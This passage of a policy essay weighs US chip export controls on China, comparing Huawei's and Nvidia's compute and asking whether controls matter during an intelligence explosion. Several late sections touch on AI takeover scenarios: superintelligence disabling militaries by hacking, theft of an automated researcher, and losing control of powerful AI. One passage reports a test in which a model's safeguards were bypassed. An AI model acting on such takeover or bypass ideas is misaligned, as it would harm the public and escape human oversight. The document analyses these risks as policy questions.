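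MERICS, a German research institute on China, puts SMIC about five years behind TSMC, based on when each made 7 nm chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. The gap may grow, as Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm this decade, while TSMC moves on to 1.4 nm.

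*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use. But PhoneArena expects SMIC to use one for 28 nm chips by 2027 (*SMIC is testing the first Chinese-built immersion lithograhy machine*), a generation that TSMC was already mass-producing in 2011. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls lithography the "most stubborn bottleneck" in China's tool industry. SMEE has only 4% of the world market even for simple machines, where it does best. To make AI chips, SMIC will probably depend for years on the machines it bought from ASML.

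### Limits on tool sales and servicing

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, targets that dependence. It would force allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their controls or face American restrictions on their toolmakers, and it would probably cover both the sale and servicing of immersion DUV machines (Ma, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, 2026). Allies would have 150 days to comply (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits*, 2026). Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

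The Dutch government strongly opposes the bill. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" around the start of December. His trade minister told parliament that if the bill passes, the Netherlands will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU.

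A servicing ban could work much faster than a sales ban because SMIC might lose existing output without repairs and spare parts, while a lack of new machines keeps it from expanding much. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, denies that a servicing ban would reduce output. He said in November that if ASML's engineers left, another company would immediately service the machines under a different brand, and Chinese factories would keep running (王 (2026), in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*). He said this had already happened with other toolmakers' equipment.

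ASML's finance chief argues that the bill would speed up China's development of competing tools (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, so it has a commercial interest in both arguments. The arguments also conflict somewhat, because if Chinese factories can manage easily without ASML's engineers, a servicing ban gives them little new reason to replace its machines. A machine can also keep running while losing precision, which lowers the yield, and Fouquet gave no figures on that.

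### Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei

SMIC's processors are useless for most AI work without fast memory, and Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's output treats HBM as the tightest constraint through 2028. The model starts from SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM each month: 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 a year later, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes five months from starting a wafer to finishing an AI chip. Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. It also gets everything from XMC, a smaller maker with a tenth of CXMT's output. In simplified form,

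compute produced = HBM wafers × usable memory per wafer × compute per unit of memory

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips (H100e) in 2026, under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The share could be as high as 6% at the edge of the confidence intervals. Huawei's total includes chips with stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory. Chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) come to about 0.5% of Nvidia's output. By 2028, Chinese HBM would support about 1 million H100e, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

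| Nvidia's advantage if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Compute per unit of memory | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total compute | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71-fold | 32-fold |

In this forecast, CXMT and XMC close most of the memory gap, but Nvidia's chips improve so quickly that the total gap only halves. By 2028, Huawei's weaker processors hold it back almost as much as its memory supply does. Better Chinese memory factories would then help less, and SMIC's lack of EUV lithography would be a bigger problem.

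The gap stays above 20-fold even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, but the forecast depends on uncertain inputs. Two assumptions about timing cut the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four. Nvidia hasn't settled the design of Rubin Ultra, which the model treats as Nvidia's main chip for 2028, and reports of its memory range from 192 gigabytes to one terabyte. If processors or packaging run short before memory does, Huawei will make fewer chips than the model predicts, and the gap would be wider than forecast.

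Smuggling more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help Huawei but not close its gap with Nvidia. If Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic HBM, its 2028 output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers that much smuggling implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion.

Epoch AI also works out an optimistic case for 2030, in which China's HBM capacity is 18 times its level at the end of 2026. Huawei then makes 12 to 18 million H100e that year, less than Nvidia is making in 2026. If Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, it would still be about seven times Huawei's in 2030, close to today's ratio between American and Chinese compute. If Nvidia's output doubled from 2028 to 2030, it would be about 13 times Huawei's. Epoch AI describes this case as much rougher than the rest of its forecast, because nobody outside Huawei knows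 the specifications of the chip the company plans to sell in 2030.

### Larger systems, stacked chips and better software

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system, due at the end of 2026, links 8,192 chips with a total of about 4,100 H100e. One of Nvidia's 72-chip racks has about 180 H100e, so the Huawei system has about as much peak arithmetic as 23 of those racks.

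The difficulty is moving data between so many chips. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei groups its chips into racks of 64, then into sets of 1,024, and then joins eight sets. Chips that are far apart share connections, which can get congested. This may matter less for mixture-of-experts models, which can spread their parts over many chips and send small messages between them. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large systems, but Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how well this one works. Better connections also only help a model use more of the chips' existing computing power and don't increase it.

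Huawei's longer-term plan, LogicFolding, is to stack two or more processor layers. This fits more transistors into the same area without finer lithography and shortens the wires between them. Huawei says folding raised the transistor density of its 2026 phone chip by 54%. China has a strong packaging industry, and most of the tools for bonding two layers are not under export controls.

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an AI chip hundreds, so an AI chip's heat is harder to remove. A stack also works only if both dies are good. If 70% of phone-chip dies are good, as in the earlier example, about half of two-layer phone-chip stacks would work, but only about 1% of stacks made from 800-square-millimeter dies would. Huawei plans its first folded AI chip for 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack chips in 2028, using layers made with a 1.6 nm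 process.

Huawei's software may improve sooner, because every developer that has to use its Ascend chips finds faults in CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA programming tools. Huawei can then fix them, much as Nvidia did with CUDA. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascends, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also report that Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. Over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

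### Evidence that China could move faster

Outsiders have underestimated SMIC before. In August 2023, Huawei began selling a phone with a 7 nm SMIC chip that, according to Reframed's *China’s secret EUV machine isn’t just a prototype*, "wasn't supposed to exist" under sanctions. Forecasts of AI chip production have also been too low. In July 2025, Epoch AI cited reports that Huawei was aiming to make 400,000 Ascend chips that year. Epoch now estimates that Huawei made 800,000.

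These mistakes aren't equally important. The phone chip showed that SMIC could do more with DUV machines than many people had expected. The extra Ascends relied heavily on TSMC dies and Samsung memory, so they are better evidence of Huawei's skill at getting foreign parts than of what Chinese factories can make.

The consultancy Futurum is far more optimistic about China than Epoch AI is. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* forecasts that foreign constraints will stop holding back China's AI chips in 2027 or 2028, and that Chinese memory makers will reach HBM4, the newest type of high-bandwidth memory, in 2028. Futurum notes that Huawei's revenue from AI chips grew almost 14-fold in nine quarters. That is about 3.2-fold a year, no faster than the world's stock of AI compute has grown, and part of the growth came from chips with TSMC dies.

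Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, disputes this in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* and argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia. Both may be biased, since Huang wants permission to sell in China and McGuire served in the administration that wrote most of the controls. The production figures support McGuire for the next few years, but they are much weaker evidence about the 2030s, when a Chinese EUV machine could narrow the gap.

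### Whether the controls created China's chip drive

As Anthropic says, China's chip drive is older than the export controls. China's 2017 AI plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and named hardware as a weak point. CXMT was founded a year before the plan. King's College London describes a state venture fund of about $138 billion that now backs AI, chips and quantum computing.

The controls still led more customers to buy Chinese products. Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls and, by Huang's account, 50% in May 2025. Chinese toolmakers probably gained customers in the same way. Beijing is also redirecting much of a $47.5 billion chip fund toward lithography and design software. Chinese policymakers have strong incentives to push harder for self-reliance, according to Brookings (2026).

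So far, though, lost supplies have hurt Chinese chipmakers more than extra demand has helped them, because more orders won't give Huawei more HBM. But if TSMC could still make Huawei's chips, China would have less reason to depend on SMIC. The effect on Chinese toolmakers will take longer to appear. If guaranteed customers help them produce a good EUV machine a few years earlier than they otherwise would, the controls will have reduced China's compute in the 2020s but made it a stronger competitor in the 2030s.

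### Data centers and power

A country needs data centers to run its chips. Colossus 2 was ready much sooner than Horinger, but it began next to an existing building, and two sites aren't enough to tell which country generally builds data centers faster.

China builds power supply faster than the United States. In 2024 it added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity, mostly solar and wind, compared with about 50 in the United States. China's first Hualong One reactor took under six years to build (2015 to 2021), while the Vogtle 3 reactor in Georgia took ten (2013 to 2023). For the typical US power plant that opened in 2023, developers had requested a grid connection about five years earlier. Some data center developers avoid the wait by installing their own gas turbines. JPMorganChase counts China's "vast energy infrastructure" among the country's main strengths in AI.

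This strength is of limited use for now. At Horinger's efficiency, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 2 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the generating capacity China adds in a year. Nvidia's would need nearly 20 gigawatts, even though they do about 2.5 times as much arithmetic per watt. Most of Nvidia's chips go to the United States, where they could take up more than a quarter of a year's new capacity. Electricity is therefore more likely to slow the United States than China. If chips in the United States had to wait a year for power, sales figures would overstate how many were running there, while China could probably switch on its own chips almost as soon as it got them.

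### The leader's dependence on Taiwan

The American lead depends on factories that the United States doesn't control. CFR's *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that a conflict in Taiwan would threaten the future of the American AI industry. TSMC is expanding production in Arizona, but more slowly than at home. It began making 2 nm chips in Taiwan in late 2025 and aims to make them in Arizona by 2028, according to *Geopolitics*, an online primer on the chip industry.

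The Chinese economy as a whole has even more to lose. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, based on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. An analysis in Insurance Journal (2026) estimates that a war over Taiwan would cut China's GDP by 11% in the first year and America's by 6.6%.

These figures cover whole economies, and the AI lead would change differently. At the end of 2026 the United States may have about 37 million H100e and China about 3.4 million inside the country, a ratio of 11. Suppose a war stopped all production in Taiwan, the United States got no new chips, and China added 1 million H100e a year from its own factories. The ratio would fall to about 7 after two years. American developers would still be well ahead, but they would lose the rapid growth that made their lead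 so large. This may overstate China's growth, since its factories also need foreign materials and spare parts, which a war would probably cut off.

Lawfare raises the concern that chip controls weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield," the idea that China won't attack an island whose chips it needs. If Beijing can't buy TSMC's best chips anyway, it loses less by destroying the factories. Epoch AI's estimate suggests the shield still offers some protection, because Chinese industry depends heavily on chips that the AI controls don't cover.

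The American chip supply chain also depends on China. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use. Beijing has already used this leverage by cutting off exports of rare earths and magnets in response to American controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restore those exports.

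### Whether AI could shorten these steps

Advanced AI could probably speed up software development most, because it can write code and immediately test it on existing chips. doubleAI's threefold gain in output on unchanged Nvidia hardware is an early example. A capable AI system might bring Huawei's CANN software close to Nvidia's CUDA in a fraction of the time CUDA took to develop, and chip designs could also improve quickly.

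Raising yield is harder because engineers have to change the process, run wafers through the factory, measure the defects and try again. If each round takes five months and a new process needs eight rounds, the work takes 40 months. An AI system that found the causes of defects faster might cut that to four rounds, or 20 months, but each round would still take about five months. AI can also simulate EUV mirrors and plasma, but somebody still has to polish the mirrors and run the light source for thousands of hours to see what breaks.

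A follower might gain more from AI's help than the leader. ASML has already shown that EUV machines work, and AI usually finds problems with a known solution easier than open-ended ones. But the follower gets strong AI later and has fewer chips to run it on. Even if AI halved the time each step takes, a Chinese EUV machine that would otherwise take ten years would arrive around the end of 2031, and a new factory would still take at least a year to build.

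## The argument that controls matter most during an intelligence explosion

At today's pace of progress, chip controls give the United States only a few months' advantage. Supporters of strict controls argue that those months could matter far more during an intelligence explosion.

If automation made the leader's research ten times as fast as today's, the leader would make two and a half years of progress at today's pace in three months. Delaying the follower's automation by three more months would therefore add that much to the lead, provided the follower couldn't copy the leader's discoveries in the meantime.

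The full argument has five premises:

1. Takeoff will begin within a few years.
2. Compute limits progress during takeoff.
3. Followers can't make enough chips of their own before then.
4. Controls adopted now will noticeably reduce followers' compute by then.
5. A lead during takeoff has lasting effects.

### Three versions of the argument

In a 2024 essay in the Situational Awareness series, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive," because the leader could have systems far beyond human level while its rival had only roughly human-level AI. But he put little faith in chip controls. China could already make 7 nm chips, which he considered good enough, and he expected electricity to limit the largest training clusters more than chips would. He worried more that China would steal algorithms or finished models from poorly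 secured American labs.

A year later, AI Futures Project told readers interested in the race that "we can't think of anything more important than enforcing chip sanctions." It expects 2027 and 2028 to be the crucial period. If enforcement is poor, it expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030, whereas strict enforcement would give a strong lead that lasts until 2035 or beyond.

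Anthropic calls 2026 "the breakaway opportunity for American AI" and describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes in its export controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China doesn't match the newest ones until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models trail by only a few months. There, China also exports data centers full of older Chinese chips, because American chips that it buys, smuggles or rents cover much of its demand at home. Anthropic would profit from the first scenario, since its Chinese competitors would be weaker.

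### Whether takeoff is near

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) disputes the first premise. It argues that AI scaling seemed to have "hit a wall", so strict controls would mainly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market. It concedes that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence (AI far better than people at all intellectual work) had been a few years away and had required the best chips. The article also reports the opposite view, held by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and his co-author Tal Feldman. They argue that if superintelligence is achievable, rivals couldn't quickly copy it, and Washington should tighten controls on the whole chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability."

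The claim about a wall was out of date within months. By October, METR had found that Anthropic's benchmark progress had doubled in speed. But the conditional part of the Brookings argument still holds, because someone who expects takeoff in the late 2030s has much less reason to want strict controls now. Fast progress is also not yet a takeoff, and in September the feedback from better AI to faster research was probably still too weak to sustain itself. A takeoff in 2027 or 2028 is possible, but nobody can be confident of it.

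### Whether China already has enough compute

In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that China had long passed the amount of compute that should worry Americans. He said Anthropic had trained Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities, on a "fairly mundane" amount of ordinary hardware, and that China had plenty of such hardware. He added that China's cheap energy makes up for weaker chips, since a company with free electricity can use more of them.

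Dwarkesh Patel replied that there is no threshold and that every additional chip helps. A country with more compute can train a better model and run more copies of it, and a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. The same is true of automated researchers, whose number depends directly on compute. The energy Huang points to doesn't help China much while a memory shortage limits how many chips Huawei can make. But Huang is right that a country with a seventh of the leader's compute could start its own takeoff. Controls could delay and slow that takeoff, but they probably couldn't prevent it.

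Barath Harithas argues in his CSIS paper that China can pool enough chips to compete for now. If he is right, the controls will be weakest in the years that AI Futures Project considers crucial. But by the end of 2026, even a Chinese project with pooled chips may have far less compute than OpenAI.

### Whether controls can act in time

*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an essay from the effective altruism community, argues that "if timelines are short, it's too late" for chip policy, and that if they are long, the country that benefits most from AI wins, whoever makes the chips. The author later conceded that export controls probably matter, even if policies to build chip factories don't.

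The first half of this objection is right about factories and chipmaking tools, which take years to affect the supply of chips. It is mostly wrong about finished chips, because most of the chips that will be in use in 2028 don't exist yet. If the world's stock of compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips made after 2026 will provide 84% of it at the end of 2028.

Suppose China has 3.4 million H100e at the end of 2026, out of a world total of 50 million. If it gets 7% of new chips, from its own factories and from smugglers, it will have 22 million H100e two years later. If the United States stops the smuggling and China gets only 4%, it will have 14 million, or 36% less. That would add about two months to the American lead if effective compute grows 12-fold a year. The effect would be smaller for a takeoff in 2027, because China would have only 26% less by the end of that year and its developers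 need time to install new chips and train models on them.

Better enforcement is cheap. AI Futures Project cites a CNAS recommendation to spend $57 million on it, and the agency that enforces the controls has a total budget of about $200 million.

### Whether a lead would last

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's military lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people.

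AI Futures Project models a 25-fold speed-up in AI research. At that speed, a 12-month lead would bring 25 years' worth of progress, but a three-month lead would bring only about six. Research would have to run about 100 times as fast as today for a three-month lead to equal the Gulf War gap. Weapons research would probably speed up less than AI research, because engineers have to build and test what they design. But Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligence might be able to disable an enemy's military by hacking alone, which needs no factories. He also thinks it could find and destroy nuclear submarines, but the drones and missile defenses he has in mind would need a lot of manufacturing.

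A lead can have lasting effects without producing a final winner. Senator Tim Scott told a December hearing that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Anthropic thinks the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest. Its best evidence that being first helps is a modest example. With early access to Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025, and those flaws stay fixed even after rivals build similar models.

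### Early or late takeoff, strict or loose controls

The choice of policy depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives. The International Center for Law and Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* describes the core debate as whether it is two or three years away or a decade or more. The table shows how timing and policy could together affect the American lead. Each cell gives the ratio of American to Chinese compute when takeoff begins and the time lead that ratio implies if effective compute has been growing 12-fold a year.

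| When takeoff begins | Strict controls | Loose controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12 to 1 (12 months) | 7 to 1 (9 months) |
| 2035, if strict controls slow Chinese chipmaking | 5 to 1 (8 months) | 3 to 1 (5 months) |
| 2035, if strict controls speed it up | 2 to 1 (3 months) | 3 to 1 (5 months) |

The ratios for 2027 come from Rhodium Group's scenarios. Those for 2035 are only illustrations, since nobody can forecast Chinese chip production that far ahead. If strict controls slow Chinese chipmaking, they give the United States a larger lead whenever takeoff comes. If they speed it up, they help in 2027 and hurt in 2035, so the choice depends on the probability of an early takeoff, p. Because a time lead depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, strict controls give a larger expected lead if

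p × ln(12/7) > (1 − p) × ln(3/2)

This is true if p is above 43%. The threshold depends on how much the controls help China's chip industry.

| Compute ratio in 2035 under strict controls (3 under loose ones) | Strict controls give a larger expected lead if the probability of early takeoff is |
|---|---|
| 5 | anything |
| 2.5 | above 25% |
| 2 | above 43% |
| 1 | above 67% |

This calculation ignores lost sales and the risk of retaliation. Including them would raise the thresholds. It also assumes that a given percentage change in the lead matters as much in 2027 as in 2035. Someone who thinks an early takeoff would be more dangerous, because there would be less time to prepare, might accept strict controls at a lower probability.

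Making controls too strict could also have longer-lasting effects than making them too loose. A chip sold to China in 2026 will be of little use at the frontier by the early 2030s, but a Chinese factory that exists only because of the controls could still be competing then.

### How much the controls help Chinese chipmakers

The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* concludes that the controls have "supercharged" China's long effort to make its own chips. *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI* (Sehgal and Harrison, 2025, who work for an investment firm) gives an estimate that China's semiconductor self-sufficiency rose from 15% in 2019 to 25% in 2025. That estimate covers all kinds of chips, and some of the increase would have happened without the controls.

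Beijing's decisions suggest that looser American rules wouldn't slow China's chipmaking effort much. When Washington allowed H20 and H200 sales, Beijing restricted the imports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that Beijing can approve imports selectively. If it lets in foreign chips only when they don't threaten Huawei, loose controls add to China's compute without taking many customers from its chipmakers. The third row of the first table would then be too pessimistic about strict controls.

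Some Chinese developers describe the controls as a serious constraint, while officials tend to present them as futile or hostile. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips", not money. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, whom Anthropic quotes, called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow self-sufficiency. In November, Beijing accused Washington of using spying claims as a pretext for a technological "blockade", according to *AI and spies* (2026).

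Both groups have a motive for what they say, since developers want chips and officials want Washington to drop the controls. But leaving 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong means forgoing a lot of compute, which would be a strange choice for a government that expected AI to decide the balance of power in 2027 or 2028. Beijing probably either doubts that takeoff is so close or thinks dependence on American chips is the greater danger.

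The effect on Chinese chipmaking also depends on what Washington restricts. A ban on finished chips sends customers to Huawei, while controls on chipmaking tools and memory limit what Huawei can make. Tool controls take longer to work, so a government would concentrate on them if it expected a late takeoff. If it expected an early one, it would concentrate on restricting the sale and rental of finished chips and on stopping smuggling. AI Futures Project thinks that export controls, if strictly enforced and extended to equipment and components, could delay China's independence in chips from the early 2030s to the late 2030s.

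### Nvidia's case for selling

Huang wants Chinese developers to keep using American chips. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate, he said America benefits most when the world's AI runs on American technology, and that the country should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. He had told Dwarkesh Patel in April that half of the world's AI developers are in China. If they design their open models for Huawei's chips, he argued, countries that adopt those models will buy Huawei's chips too.

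The Trump administration used a similar argument when it approved H20 sales. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the approval as a possible move to a "sliding scale", under which Nvidia could sell better chips as Huawei's improve. That would keep Huawei from having the Chinese market to itself, but each advance by Huawei would also give China access to better American chips.

When Dwarkesh Patel objected that the next few years might be critical, Huang answered that the world's models then had to be built on American technology during those years. This doesn't answer the objection, because an American chip in a Chinese data center does as much for Chinese AI research as a Chinese chip of the same speed. Chinese companies have also built rival models on American hardware. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* reports that of the 103 models they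 created in one year, they trained 100 on American hardware. Just Security, a national security law journal, adds that Chinese companies are developing software that runs on any maker's chips, which would make it easier to switch away from Nvidia later.

Huang's claim that China has plenty of chips is also hard to reconcile with the black market. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he acknowledged to senators in December that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia would profit from the sales whether takeoff comes early or late, but its case is much stronger for a late takeoff, when today's chips will be obsolete though the habits of programmers and customers may still matter.

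### Waiting until takeoff begins

A ban on chip sales widens a compute lead slowly, so it might come too late if the United States kept selling chips for the revenue and banned sales only when takeoff began. If the United States had seven times China's compute and China got no more chips at all, the ratio would rise to only 8.8 after three months and 11 after six, and the takeoff might be mostly over by then.

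Washington would also have to recognize that takeoff had begun. The first clear signs would probably appear inside an AI company, and even METR's public report on Anthropic leaves out much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Writing the rules takes time as well, and the Commerce Department needed 18 months to replace the Diffusion Rule. Beijing could also infer from a sudden ban that something important had happened in an American lab.

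Cutting off rented chips works immediately. If Chinese firms had lost access at the end of 2025 to all the chips they rented abroad, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would have risen by more than half. A complete ban on new chips would take about six months to raise the ratio as much.

### Selling chips or renting them

RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) recommends renting for this reason. A chip sold to China is "gone forever", but an American cloud company can keep the hardware, check who its customers are, and shut off access in a crisis. RAND adds that every rental renewal is a chance to negotiate, whereas buyers replace chips only every three to four years.

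That last advantage may be small in practice. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have signed contracts for five to seven years, which is longer than the replacement cycle. With contracts that long, the power to break one would matter more than the chance to renew it.

Suppose Washington lets China have an extra million H100e on top of 3.4 million. If China buys the chips, it has 4.4 million when takeoff begins. If it rents them and Washington cuts access in time, it is back to 3.4 million, and the American lead is about five weeks longer, at 12-fold annual growth, than if China had bought them. But China will have used the chips until then, and it keeps any models it trained on them. Someone who cares only about the lead at takeoff should therefore prefer renting the chips to selling them, and prefer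 doing neither to renting.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's AI compute by more than 60%. Tan notes that this renting could benefit the US, because American intelligence agencies can legally collect information about foreign customers from US cloud providers. Chinese companies probably prefer data centers in third countries for this reason.

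Tan says Washington can cut cloud access "only once", since Chinese companies would not trust American clouds afterwards. Washington has already partly used this option with the November licensing rule from BIS. If BIS grants many licenses, it keeps some power to cut access later. If it refuses most of them, it gets the benefit now but has little left to cut.

The November rule doesn't cover chips inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, which had passed the House when Tan wrote in May, would let BIS restrict remote use of those chips too. Providers have the technical means to cut off access very quickly. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes a US government letter that restricted sending Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models abroad. Anthropic responded by shutting off access in its own software, although it was unclear whether existing law covered remote use.

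### How a follower might react

A wider gap would give China stronger reasons to steal American models, because stealing the leader's best model saves a follower as much time as it is behind. Aschenbrenner warned that China could steal an automated researcher, start its own intelligence explosion, and might overtake the United States if it was less careful. To overtake it with a seventh of the compute, China would need to be much less careful or much better at using its chips. Still, a single theft could remove much of the value of strict chip controls if the labs lack strong security.

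China could also restrict rare earth exports again. It imposed sweeping limits in 2025 after Washington extended export controls to companies majority-owned by restricted Chinese firms, and both sides then suspended the measures for a year. Tan reports that China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which American weapons makers depend.

A Chinese attack on Taiwan would be the most dangerous reaction. It would cut off most of the leader's new chips, but it would do little to change a takeoff that had already started. If the leader's compute was growing 2.5-fold a year, losing all new chips for a three-month takeoff would leave it with 20% less at the end than it would otherwise have had. Losing them two years earlier would leave it with 84% less. A Chinese government that expected a takeoff it couldn't win would therefore have the strongest military reason to attack beforehand,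 in the same years when strict controls were widening the gap. The enormous damage a war would do to China's economy is a reason not to attack.

A follower might also cut safety work to save time. Anthropic says that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of last year. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern misuse by customers, so they are weak evidence of how carefully a Chinese lab would handle an automated research workforce. They also come from an American competitor of these labs and a US government agency.

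A longer lead can give the leading developer time to be cautious. Aschenbrenner thinks a developer might need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are safe. A developer with a two-year lead could do this and stay ahead, while one with a two-month lead would fall behind. Anthropic similarly argues that a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly.

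But the US lead over China can be longer than the leading American company's lead over its domestic rivals. If the best American developer is a year ahead of China and two months ahead of its nearest American competitor, it would still lose first place by pausing for six months. It would use its lead over China for safety only if its American rivals paused too, by choice or because the government made them, and chip controls on China do nothing to bring that about.

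### Whether an agreement would serve both sides better

AI Futures Project supports chip sanctions but would most like the two countries to stop racing and agree on a framework for developing AI responsibly. The argument is that both would suffer if either lost control of a powerful AI system.

Suppose an all-out race has a 20% chance of ending in disaster for both countries, and that otherwise the winner gets all the benefits of superintelligence. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning when there is no disaster, it can expect 64% of the benefits from racing, and the follower can expect 16%. An agreement to go slowly that cuts the risk of disaster to 5% would give the two countries an expected 95% of the benefits to divide. Both can gain, because that is 15 percentage points more than their combined total from racing.

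If stricter controls raise the leader's chance of winning to 90%, the race is worth 72% to the leader and 8% to the follower. The leader can then demand a larger share in an agreement, but the total gain from agreeing is still 15 points, so in this example the case for a deal remains. Controls could weaken that case if a large lead made the leader careful even without an agreement, because the deal would then prevent fewer disasters.

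Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that any government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling months behind could leave it behind permanently, so each side will be tempted to break the agreement and race ahead. He expected a leading alliance of democracies to impose safety rules on everyone else. Anthropic thinks talks with China go best when the United States has a large lead. Huang, who wants fewer controls, says that treating China as an enemy prevents the conversations between researchers that would make both sides safer.

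Controls give Washington something to offer. The Trump administration has already suspended newly expanded rules partly in return for rare earths, so it could also trade chips for limits on dangerous AI projects. The offer is worth less if Beijing doesn't want the chips, and it may prefer to wait if it expects to make plenty of its own in the 2030s.

An agreement that limited compute would also require each side to know roughly how many chips the other has. Export controls make this harder by giving Chinese companies reasons to hide their chips. Harithas suggests that China could conceal large clusters at industrial sites such as aluminum smelters, and that the United States might discover major advances one to two years late. Chips that report their own location could help enforce the controls and verify an agreement. Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to detect smuggling,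 but inspectors would still have to find the hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled into China.
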